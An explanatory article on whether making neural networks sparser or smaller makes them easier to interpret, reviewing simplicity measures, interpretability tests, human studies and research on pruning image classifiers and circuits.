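# Does making neural networks simpler make them easier to interpret?

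## What "simple" and "interpretable" mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. People design the training procedure that sets these values through repeated small corrections on examples, but they don't choose the values themselves. An engineer can print out every value in a network that recognises faces or writes text and still have no idea how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Many researchers have tried to make this easier by simplifying the network, on the reasonable guess that a smaller or sparser network is easier to understand. Whether the guess is right depends a good deal on what one counts as simple and how one checks that someone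 has understood the network.

### From weights to circuits

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the weights between two layers form a table of numbers called a matrix. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A network can therefore have sparse weights, meaning that most are zero, without having sparse activations, and vice versa.

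Researchers describe what a network represents in terms of features, such as "inside a quoted string". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts whether a concept is present and has a causal effect on it. If "inside a quoted string" is a feature in this sense, increasing its activation should make a language model write as though a quotation were open.

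A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. Interpretation would be easier if every neuron were like this, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features with no obvious connection. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that biologists have found the same thing in brains. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also occur in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

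A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They draw it as a diagram of nodes and edges. In the most detailed version, a node is a single activation and an edge is a single nonzero weight. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation. They replace an activation with zero, its average or its value on some other input, run the rest of the network as normal, and see what happens to the output.

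Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. This standard is demanding because a tidy diagram of the network doesn't meet it unless someone can use the diagram for one of these purposes.

### Ways to count simplicity

The most literal measure of simplicity is the number of nonzero weights, written ‖W‖₀, since a reader can ignore any connection whose weight is zero. A common training penalty on the sum of absolute weights, Σ|w|, shrinks small weights, but Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) point out in *How Simple Can It Get?* that gradient-based training with this penalty does not reliably reach exact zeros. When they fitted compact equations to loan and fraud data, they needed a separate step to remove the small terms.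 The count also doesn't show how the connections are arranged, since a thousand connections can form a hundred short chains or one tangle.

Activation sparsity counts the neurons with hᵢ(x) ≠ 0 on a single input x, usually averaged over many inputs. If 20 of 10,000 neurons are active, a person explaining the network's answer to that input has only 20 neurons to examine. They still have to work out what each of the 20 represents, and all 10,000 may need explaining over the full range of inputs.

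The weight norm, most often the sum of squares Σw², measures how large the weights are. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pushes it down. A network can have a small norm even when every connection is present. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different norms. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double all the weights into a neuron and halve all the weights out of it without changing the output.

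Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, it can be written as the product of two thin matrices with a total of 10,000 entries. Effective dimension is a similar count that accounts for some directions mattering much more than others. One common version is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the separate directions. It equals 5 when five directions share the variance equally and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. Other versions count the directions needed for training. Every version counts a direction the same way whether it corresponds to one nameable concept or a blend of fifty.

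Description length is the number of bits needed to write the network down. If k of a network's n weights are nonzero and each nonzero weight takes b bits, a plain code needs about log₂C(n, k) + kb bits, where the first term is the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero. A better code may need fewer, so description length depends on the code. A short description can also be hard to read, as a compressed file is.

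The learning coefficient measures a network's complexity. It is lower for networks with more degeneracy, which is the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes.

### Ways to test for interpretability

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes an early numerical test for matching single neurons with human concepts. It took a large collection of images with regions labelled "lamp", "grass" and so on, and compared those regions with where a neuron was strongly active. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect detector gets 1. In a network trained to recognise places, the test found neurons for heads, castles, lamps and stairways. The matches are looser than these names suggest, since the neurons shown in the project's gallery score between about 0.06 and 0.29. The method can also find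 only concepts on its list. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) adds that matching a listed concept and being readable to people do not always go together.

Circuit size is the number of nodes or edges in the smallest circuit that still performs a task. It is easy to compute and to compare between networks, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls it "only a proxy for interpretability". To see whether the small circuits made sense, the researchers read the circuits for three tasks by hand. They chose tasks that seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time.

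Because researchers' time is scarce, language models now do some of the work of interpreting neurons. One model looks at inputs on which a neuron is active and writes a description. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on new inputs, and the automated interpretability score measures how accurate the predictions are. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) credits Bills and colleagues (2023) and Paulo and colleagues (2025) with showing that this works at scale. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that the predicting model can get the answer without using the description, in which case a high score is not evidence that the description is good. Similarly, Barez and colleagues report that a system with no access to a network's internals can solve the standard benchmarks for tools that translate activations into words.

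Automatic scores can still be useful. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computed how clear a component's theme is and how many themes it mixes, and these measures correlated above 0.74 with people's judgments in user studies. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, an older type of image model, usually scored worse on them. This is a first small piece of evidence against the guess that smaller networks are easier to interpret.

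Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or circuit matches what the whole network does. Barez and colleagues split it into two ratios. If M is the network's performance on some behaviour, then

sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole network)

necessity = 1 − M(network without the circuit) / M(whole network)

Suppose a network gets 90% of questions right, its circuit alone gets 72%, and the network with the circuit ablated gets 18%. Both ratios are then 0.8. According to the survey, circuits in the literature are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Faithfulness does not measure whether people can understand an explanation, since the complete network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. The survey, however, criticises researchers for showing at length how understandable their explanations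 are and checking less often whether they are true, which favours persuasive explanations.

The remaining option is to test what people can do with the model. Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output from an explanation of it, a definition that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* traces to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Barez and colleagues measure it as the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. One can make the same comparison for finding and repairing errors. Such tests come closest to Sharkey and colleagues' definition, but they are slow and expensive. They too are incomplete, because a person may learn to predict a model by habit and still know nothing about its mechanism.

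### The same function written in two ways

A very small network shows how much these measures can differ. It has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no ReLU, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. In the plain version, both matrices are the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network copies its input. For example, the input (3, 1) gives hidden activations (3, 1) and output (3, 1).

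Now we insert a 45-degree rotation and undo it in the next layer. The first matrix becomes R, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. The second becomes the reverse rotation, with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The input (3, 1) now produces hidden activations of about (1.41, 2.83), and the second layer turns these back into (3, 1). The rotated network gives the same output as the plain one for every input.

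| Measure | Plain network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Rank of each matrix | 2 | 2 |
| Description length, at 8 bits a weight | 38 bits | 64 bits |
| Hidden units active on input (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden units active on input (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Edges in the smallest circuit for the first output | 2 | 4 |
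| Output for (3, 1) with the first hidden unit at zero | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |

The two networks are equally simple when measured by norm, rank or learning coefficient. The learning coefficient is the same because the rotation maps the plain solution and its surroundings onto the rotated one without changing the loss. But when measured by the number of nonzero weights, one network is twice as complex as the other, and the gap grows with size. With 1,000 inputs, a rotation that mixes all of them raises the count from 2,000 to 2 million.

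Suppose the first input measures the redness of an image patch and the second its roundness. In the plain network, each hidden unit holds one of these, and ablating the first removes only redness. In the rotated network, one unit holds redness minus roundness and the other holds their sum, so ablating either one damages both outputs. The four edges that suffice for the rotated network's first output exclude the two from the second input, because that input's contributions cancel before they reach the output. A search that scores only the output would delete those two edges, and a person reading the result would wrongly conclude that the hidden units hold redness alone.

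The sparser version is not always easier to read. If the two inputs were the brightness of neighbouring pixels, the rotated units would be an edge detector and a measure of overall brightness, and many readers would prefer those. Which network has sparser activations depends on which inputs are common, as the rows for (3, 0) and (3, 3) show.

In real networks, activations can be rotated freely in some places but not in others. Barez and colleagues explain the difference with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of activations, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. The stream doesn't single out individual positions in the list, so a rotation doesn't change the network's output if the neighbouring weights undo it. In a hidden layer with a ReLU, the function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation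 can change the output. If we add a ReLU to the hidden units above and feed in (1, 3), the plain network still returns (1, 3), but the rotated one returns (2, 2) because the ReLU sets its negative activation to zero. The choice of axes in such a layer therefore affects the computation, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful to people.

Bau and colleagues tested whether the neurons in image networks match concepts better than random directions in the same layer do. They gradually rotated the layer's basis from its neurons towards random directions and measured the match with concepts at each step. The match got worse as they rotated further, so the units' interpretability depended on the particular directions the network had learned. Measures that don't change under rotation, such as norm and rank, cannot detect this difference.

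### Experiments with human readers

Tests with people are rare, and most use models far smaller than a modern network. Like the rotation example, an early test from 2012 compared how readable the same data was when written in two ways. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes how Murphy and colleagues turned statistics about words into lists of numbers, using either singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest directions in the data, or a method that produces sparse lists with no negative entries. The two did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans. On a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, the sparse lists reached a precision of 92.33%, compared with 46.33% for singular value decomposition. The difference is large, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of sparsity from that of excluding negative numbers.

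*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how a model's simplicity affects people's understanding of it. Participants recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which predicts a price from a weighted sum of an apartment's properties. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two properties (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The models were nearly identical in accuracy, and their rounded predictions were the same for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it was presented. For each apartment, participants in these groups guessed what the model would predict,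 saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the transparent two-property model were clearly better than the others at guessing its output (p < 0.001), which is a measure of simulatability. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-property black box followed theirs, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments were unusual ones that tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.5 million because it added $350,000 per bathroom. According to the final version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the groups that could see the model's coefficients corrected it less than the black-box groups did (p = 0.003), although understanding the model might have been expected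 to help them spot the error. The group with the transparent two-property model stayed closest to the model's price, with an average estimate of $1.48 million. On the other unusual apartment, which had a real selling price, the groups that saw the coefficients were also less accurate than the black-box groups.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why, bringing the total to 3,800 people. When they cut prices to a tenth, to match the rest of the country, the pattern came back. It disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, there was no significant difference between transparent and opaque models among participants who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The most likely explanation is that the coefficients took up attention that people would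 otherwise have spent on the apartment. This also fits the finding that people who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-property model were worse at guessing its output than the other groups with a model. Transparency did not help even with simulation when the model was not simple.

The participants were laypeople working with a linear formula, and the researchers warn against applying the numbers to other models or to experts. The distinction between "easier to predict" and "easier to catch in an error" does apply more widely, and a simple model can have one property without the other.

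In a 2026 study, Lumadjeng and colleagues started from an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 properties of a loan and simplified it in stages. Pruning it to seven properties barely lowered a standard score for picking out defaulters, from 0.886 to 0.885. Replacing the remaining exponents with plain directions ("total payment is low") lowered the score to 0.642, and a points card with yes-or-no conditions lowered it to 0.329, where random ranking would get about 0.1. Agreement with the original model's ranking also fell, from 0.846 for the pruned equation to 0.206 for the card, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers showed 36 respondents four of the simplified forms, including the pruned equation. Respondents rated the rules and cards easier to understand than the equation, but their comprehension was between 92% and 100% for every form, so the feeling of ease had little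 to do with how much they understood. Nobody saw the full equation, so the study doesn't show whether the pruning itself helped.

Colin and colleagues studied six real networks, all vision transformers, which split an image into small patches. They first corrected a flaw in earlier tests, in which participants studied images that strongly activate a neuron and then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. When the researchers replaced the studied images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could rule out the wrong image without understanding the neuron. Correcting for this reversed the published ranking of the two networks.

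In the new test, people looked at examples of a feature and clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. Others described the feature in words. The analysis included 377 participants. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a mid-sized network trained on labelled images scored 86, and a smaller version scored 80.3. Four newer general-purpose networks, each about the size of the mid-sized one, scored between 71 and 79.7. How well a network did at its tasks did not predict how readable it was. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score.

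The features in this experiment came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Every autoencoder was equally sparse, using exactly 38 features per patch, but the most and least readable networks still differed by 15 points. Readability correlated instead with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image and how well the network's broad categories matched people's.

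## Pruning trained image classifiers

Pruning removes weights from a network that is already trained, which takes much less computation than training a new sparse network. Engineers developed pruning to save storage and computing power, and they can often remove most of an image classifier's weights with little loss of accuracy. If the removed weights were only clutter, the network should be easier to interpret without them.

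### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning, the standard method, ranks weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network, and sets the smallest to zero. If a neuron has weights 0.9, −0.6 and 0.02 and its three inputs are of similar size, removing the last weight will hardly change its output.

Inputs often differ a great deal in size, especially in language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, short for "weights and activations". It gives the weight from input j to output i the score

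Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a small set of examples. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and 1, and the norms of its inputs are 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller. Wanda gives the weights scores of 5 and 1 and removes the second, which changes the neuron's output much less.

The method needs one pass through the network:

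1. Run the examples through the network and record the norm of each input to the first layer.
2. Score every weight in that layer.
3. For each output neuron, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, up to the chosen percentage.
4. Recompute the activations with the pruned layer in place, and repeat the steps for the next layer.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model without retraining it. Its average score on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. They found that comparing weights separately for each output neuron helped in language models but not in image classifiers.

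Both methods are unstructured, meaning they remove individual weights and leave the neurons in place. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters, which play the same role in convolutional networks.

Accuracy usually drops right after pruning, so engineers retrain the network while holding the removed weights at zero. Finetuning briefly trains the surviving weights from their current values. Rewinding first resets them to their values from early in the original training. Rewinding comes from research on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a dense network contains sparse subnetworks that can reach full accuracy when trained alone. Distillation trains the pruned network to reproduce the original's output probabilities and needs no labels. Many researchers also alternate between pruning and retraining. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each time leaves 0.8⁸, or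 about 16.8%, of the original weights after eight rounds.

### Single units before and after pruning

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) sets out three hypotheses. Pruning might not affect interpretability until accuracy suffers. It might improve interpretability by removing parameters that obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a network with fewer parameters has to compress its concepts into forms that people can't recognise.

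They tested these on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned by magnitude in rounds of 20%, with rewinding after each round, and repeated the experiment from three random starting points. They measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares where a unit is active with labelled regions of an image. They counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeded 0.05. They scored the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find objects and scenes.

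The number of interpretable units stayed level until 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. After 89% of the weights had been removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. The result supports the first hypothesis, at least for this measure. But network dissection measures units one at a time, so it would miss any simplification in how they work together.

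von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a different network, GoogLeNet, and a different measure. Their score uses images that strongly or weakly activate a unit and estimates, without human participants, how easily someone could use them to tell which new images will activate it. They pruned individual weights, whole filters or input channels, and found a correlation of only 0.092 between the share of weights removed and the score.

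Some of the pruned networks scored as highly interpretable even though their accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This is possible because the score measures whether a unit's activation is predictable, not whether anyone can explain the network's decisions. A unit that responds to the colour red is easy to predict even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. The score also resembles the older human tests that Colin and colleagues found people could partly pass without understanding the neuron.

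### Groups of strongly connected neurons

A network could become easier to understand as a whole, even if its units stay the same, by splitting into parts that one can study separately. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such parts in the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight's absolute value as the strength of a connection, and used an algorithm called spectral clustering to divide the points into 12 groups. Their measure of a division is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

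n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice. If two groups each have internal connections totalling 4, and the connections between them total 2, each volume is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If pruning reduces the connections between the groups to 0.5, the n-cut falls to about 0.12. A lower n-cut means the network divides more cleanly into groups.

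However, any sparse graph is easier to divide, even if its zeros are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. In one set of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 7.11. The shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 7.43, so sparsity alone accounts for most of the drop.

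Multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer, often divided more cleanly after pruning than any of their 50 shuffled copies. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks divide more cleanly relative to their shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that dropout also reliably lowered the n-cut. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages each neuron to rely on many others, so one might have expected it to raise the n-cut.

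Some evidence links these groups to what a network computes. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks had to add two different digits, which made it useful to process each half separately. These networks divided more cleanly, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs in which both halves showed the same digit.

But n-cut uses only the weights, and modular weights need not mean modular computation. Suppose one group of neurons detects shapes and another detects textures, with hardly any connections between them. The weights are modular, but recognising either an alligator or a lizard requires both groups, so explaining either decision involves studying just as many neurons as if the weights were not modular. N-cut also ignores the size of activations. As in the Wanda example, a small weight can carry a large signal,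 so two groups that look almost separate may exchange a lot of information.

Another weakness of the formula is that it counts every group's share equally, however small the group. A few nearly detached neurons can therefore lower the n-cut while the rest of the network stays as interconnected as before. Filan and colleagues found an extreme case of this in some networks trained with weight decay, and retrained them until the problem went away.

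### A comparison at five levels

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured weights and computation in the same networks. Zhang used two vision transformers trained on ImageNet with labels, DeiT-III and the older DeiT-B, and pruned them to 70% and 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda. Zhang then retrained them for two passes through the training images, either by finetuning on the labels or by distillation.

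Retraining changes even an unpruned network, so Zhang also finetuned the original network in the same way without pruning it, and used this dense control to compare interpretability. Von Rad and Seuffert had also trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for longer, but only to compare its accuracy.

The five levels were the weights, single neurons, features from sparse autoencoders, circuits, and attribution maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered for a decision. Discriminability is how well the activation of one neuron or autoencoder feature separates images of a class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Label entropy is lower when a neuron responds to fewer classes. The results below are for DeiT-III pruned with Wanda and finetuned.

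| Measure (simpler or better direction) | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 83.7 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| Modularity gap (higher) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neuron discriminability (higher) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neuron label entropy (lower) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Autoencoder feature discriminability (higher) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not measured |
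| Circuit size, % of nodes (lower) | 15.0 | about 0.24 points above dense | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Attribution map's gain over random order (higher) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights. Pruning doubled it at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled it at 90%, while finetuning alone left it unchanged. To find out where the extra structure was, Zhang also shuffled only the surviving weights, leaving the zeros in place. The gap at 70% was then 0.33 instead of 0.54, so most of the gain came from the positions of the removed weights. Pruning also raised the share of groups containing under 1% of a block's nodes from 20% to about 40%.

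### The size of a decision's circuit

Zhang looked for a circuit for each of 100 classes in a network with 74,160 nodes. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the network's decision on whether an image belongs to the class when every other node is fixed at its average activation. An optimisation procedure learned an on-off switch for each node, with one penalty for disagreeing with the network and another for each node left on. It trained each circuit to match the network's decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct labels can learn a rule that the network doesn't use.

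Circuits from two networks are only comparable if they are equally faithful, since any circuit can shrink by doing a worse job. Zhang therefore compared them at matched fidelity, measured with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of images on which the circuit and the network agree, and e is the agreement one would expect by chance. Plain agreement would be misleading here. If a network assigns only 10 of 100 images to the alligator class, a circuit that never says "alligator" agrees with it 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. This matters most for the 90% sparse networks, which often fail to recognise a class.

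For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the compared networks' circuits and trimmed the other circuits to match it. The least faithful alligator circuit, for example, came from a 90% sparse network and had a κ of 0.68. The dense network's alligator circuit had a κ of 0.72 and used 16.7% of the nodes, and trimming it to match left it with 15.8%.

At matched fidelity, the average dense circuit used 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,100. Circuits in the four networks pruned with Wanda were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. The increase is small, but all four confidence intervals exclude zero, and only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. In a separate comparison with the dense control, finetuning alone added 0.24 points to circuit size, and the 70% sparse network's circuits were another 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning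 added 2.12 points, more than Wanda did.

The circuits of different classes overlapped slightly more after pruning. Zhang counted the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a network's class circuits and divided that count by the average circuit size. The ratio was 0.177 in the dense network, 0.184 at 70% sparsity and 0.197 at 90%.

The pruned circuits do contain fewer weights than the dense network's, about 3 times fewer at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. Zhang gives this little importance because pruning removed weights everywhere, and the circuits use at least as large a share of the surviving weights (24.2% and 24.9%, compared with 22.8% in the dense network). That is a good reason not to credit pruning with reorganising the computation, but a person tracing every connection would still have fewer to trace. Even the 90% sparse circuits, however, contain roughly 2 million weights,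 too many to follow by hand.

Zhang also tried other penalties, fixed levels of fidelity and a count restricted to attention heads and hidden neurons, and none gave a statistically clear decrease in circuit size. In DeiT-B, circuits at 70% sparsity were 1.57 points larger than the dense ones. But the size of the difference depends heavily on method. On 20 of the classes, training the switches on images sorted by class instead of shuffled raised one 90% sparse network's excess over the dense network from 1.46 to 6.1 points. The direction of the difference also depends on preventing a rescaling step called LayerNorm from amplifying the nodes that remain. Without that precaution, the pruned circuits look slightly smaller, although those differences could be due to chance.

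Sparse networks may also need larger circuits simply because ablation damages them more. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse ones about half, and the 90% sparse ones almost none. Zhang checked whether this affected the results on 20 classes by replacing the ablated nodes with their activations on other images. The distilled 70% sparse network's circuits were still 1.09 points larger than the dense network's, but the difference for the 90% sparse one was no longer clear. The evidence that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them larger, particularly at high sparsity.

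### Restoring a circuit's weights

Zhang tested whether the circuits were more than arbitrary sets of nodes that happened to give the right answers. Zhang first damaged DeiT-III by pruning it to 70% in one step without retraining. Then, for each class separately, Zhang restored pruned weights that connect two nodes in that class's dense circuit and left the rest of the network pruned. If the circuit contains what the class depends on, the network should recover its ability to recognise the class.

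The restored weights made up only 3.6% of the weights in the network's blocks, but they undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Damage here means the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. A stricter comparison used weights from outside the circuit that matched the circuit's weights in number, layer and pruning score. Restoring these undid 8% of the damage, compared with 94% for the circuit's own weights.

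Accuracy on American alligators, the class that pruning damaged most, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit. This is good evidence that the dense circuits contain weights their classes depend on. Zhang did not run the test on the circuits of pruned networks, so the result doesn't show that those circuits are equally good. It also doesn't show that anyone understands the alligator circuit, which contains thousands of nodes.

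### Why the comparison needs a finetuned control

Pruning seems to have made neurons slightly more class-specific than finetuning alone did. Discriminability was 0.791 at 70% sparsity, compared with 0.773 in a network finetuned without pruning. Both scores were below the original network's 0.853, so someone comparing only the original and pruned networks would wrongly conclude that pruning made neurons less class-specific.

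Finetuning has this effect because it changes the network's predictions, and most of the measures depend on those predictions. It raised DeiT-III's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. Up to 70% sparsity, the finetuned networks' predictions all differed from the original network's by about the same amount, whether or not Zhang had pruned the networks. Finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons across the neuron, autoencoder and attribution measures. Lowering the learning rate tenfold kept accuracy at 83.0% but did not remove the problem.

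Even with the control, pruning does not reliably improve the discriminability of neurons. In DeiT-B, pruning lowered discriminability relative to the finetuned dense network. The distilled 70% sparse DeiT-III also had a lower discriminability than the original dense network, 0.818 compared with 0.853. The original can serve as the control here because distilling the dense network into itself would change almost nothing.

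Tests of attribution maps also need a control for fragility. A common test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and scores the map higher the faster the network loses confidence, on the assumption that a better map finds the important pixels sooner. Zhang's pruned networks lost confidence faster than the dense network whether pixels were deleted in the map's order or at random. The map's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense network to 0.01 at 90% sparsity, so the pruned networks' better scores were a sign of fragility.

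This casts doubt on some earlier positive results for pruning. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. With one attribution method, pruning 10–20% of the weights made the attribution maps more concentrated and improved their scores on a deletion test. With another method, the largest gains on that test came from pruning 50–70%. They reported no random-order baseline, so the pruned networks' fragility could explain part of the gains.

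They also extracted the main visual concepts behind the "parachute" class and inspected them. At 10–20% pruning, these were still mostly clear pictures of canopies. From 30% onwards, parachutes increasingly appeared with unrelated textures and water scenes, and by 70% most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% before pruning to 84.0%. The evidence is one class judged by eye, but it suggests that a network can become harder to interpret long before its accuracy drops noticeably.

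Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured the share of an attribution map that falls inside the object's outline. Fragility affects this measure less directly. They found "sweet spots", where both this measure and accuracy improved, at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. They found none for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, and concluded that pruning generally makes attribution worse. Their method repeats the full learning-rate schedule after every round of pruning, so the sparse networks also trained for longer. Comparing them with a dense network given the same extra training would show whether sparsity contributes to the sweet spots.

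### Does pruning come too late?

Zhang suggests that dense training has already organised the computation by the time pruning begins. Pruning then removes weights from that computation, and neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning rewards a simpler arrangement. Training with sparsity from the start could organise the computation differently. As evidence, Zhang cites language models trained with most weights at zero, whose circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of comparable dense models. However, that figure counts edges, and Zhang's pruned circuits also shrank by up to 9 times when measured in weights, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears.

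Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the idea some support in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, which shows what pruning removes when there is no retraining. They describe a network's output as a sum of interactions between parts of the input. In one language model, for example, the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" together raised the score of "conductors" as the next word by 1.88. They call an interaction low-order if it involves up to three parts and high-order otherwise.

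The researchers pruned whole groups of connected weights from two convolutional networks, ResNet-56 and VGG-19. Accuracy stayed at about 92% until they had removed 14.6% of ResNet-56's weights and 59.8% of VGG-19's. By then, only about 30% of the high-order interactions remained, measured by strength, compared with 82% of the low-order ones. Some of the lost interactions had raised the score of the correct class and others had lowered it by almost as much, so their effects had nearly cancelled out. Further pruning destroyed the low-order interactions too, and accuracy fell to chance.

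Light pruning therefore simplifies a network in one respect, since many of the interactions it removes are complicated and contribute little. This fits the view that pruning trims an existing computation without changing its main parts. But interactions describe only how the output depends on the input, so two networks with identical interactions can have very different circuits. Pruning can also create new interactions, which Li and colleagues regard as mostly noise, so the net change in complexity depends on both the interactions lost and those gained.

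Frankle and Bau's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Rewinding took their networks back almost to the start of training, so they had far more opportunity to reorganise than Zhang's did in two passes of finetuning, yet they gained no interpretable units. The hypothesis could still be defended on the grounds that dense training had determined which weights were kept, and that most interpretable units represented the same concepts again after retraining. Frankle and Bau also did not measure circuits, which could have become simpler without any change in the number of interpretable units.

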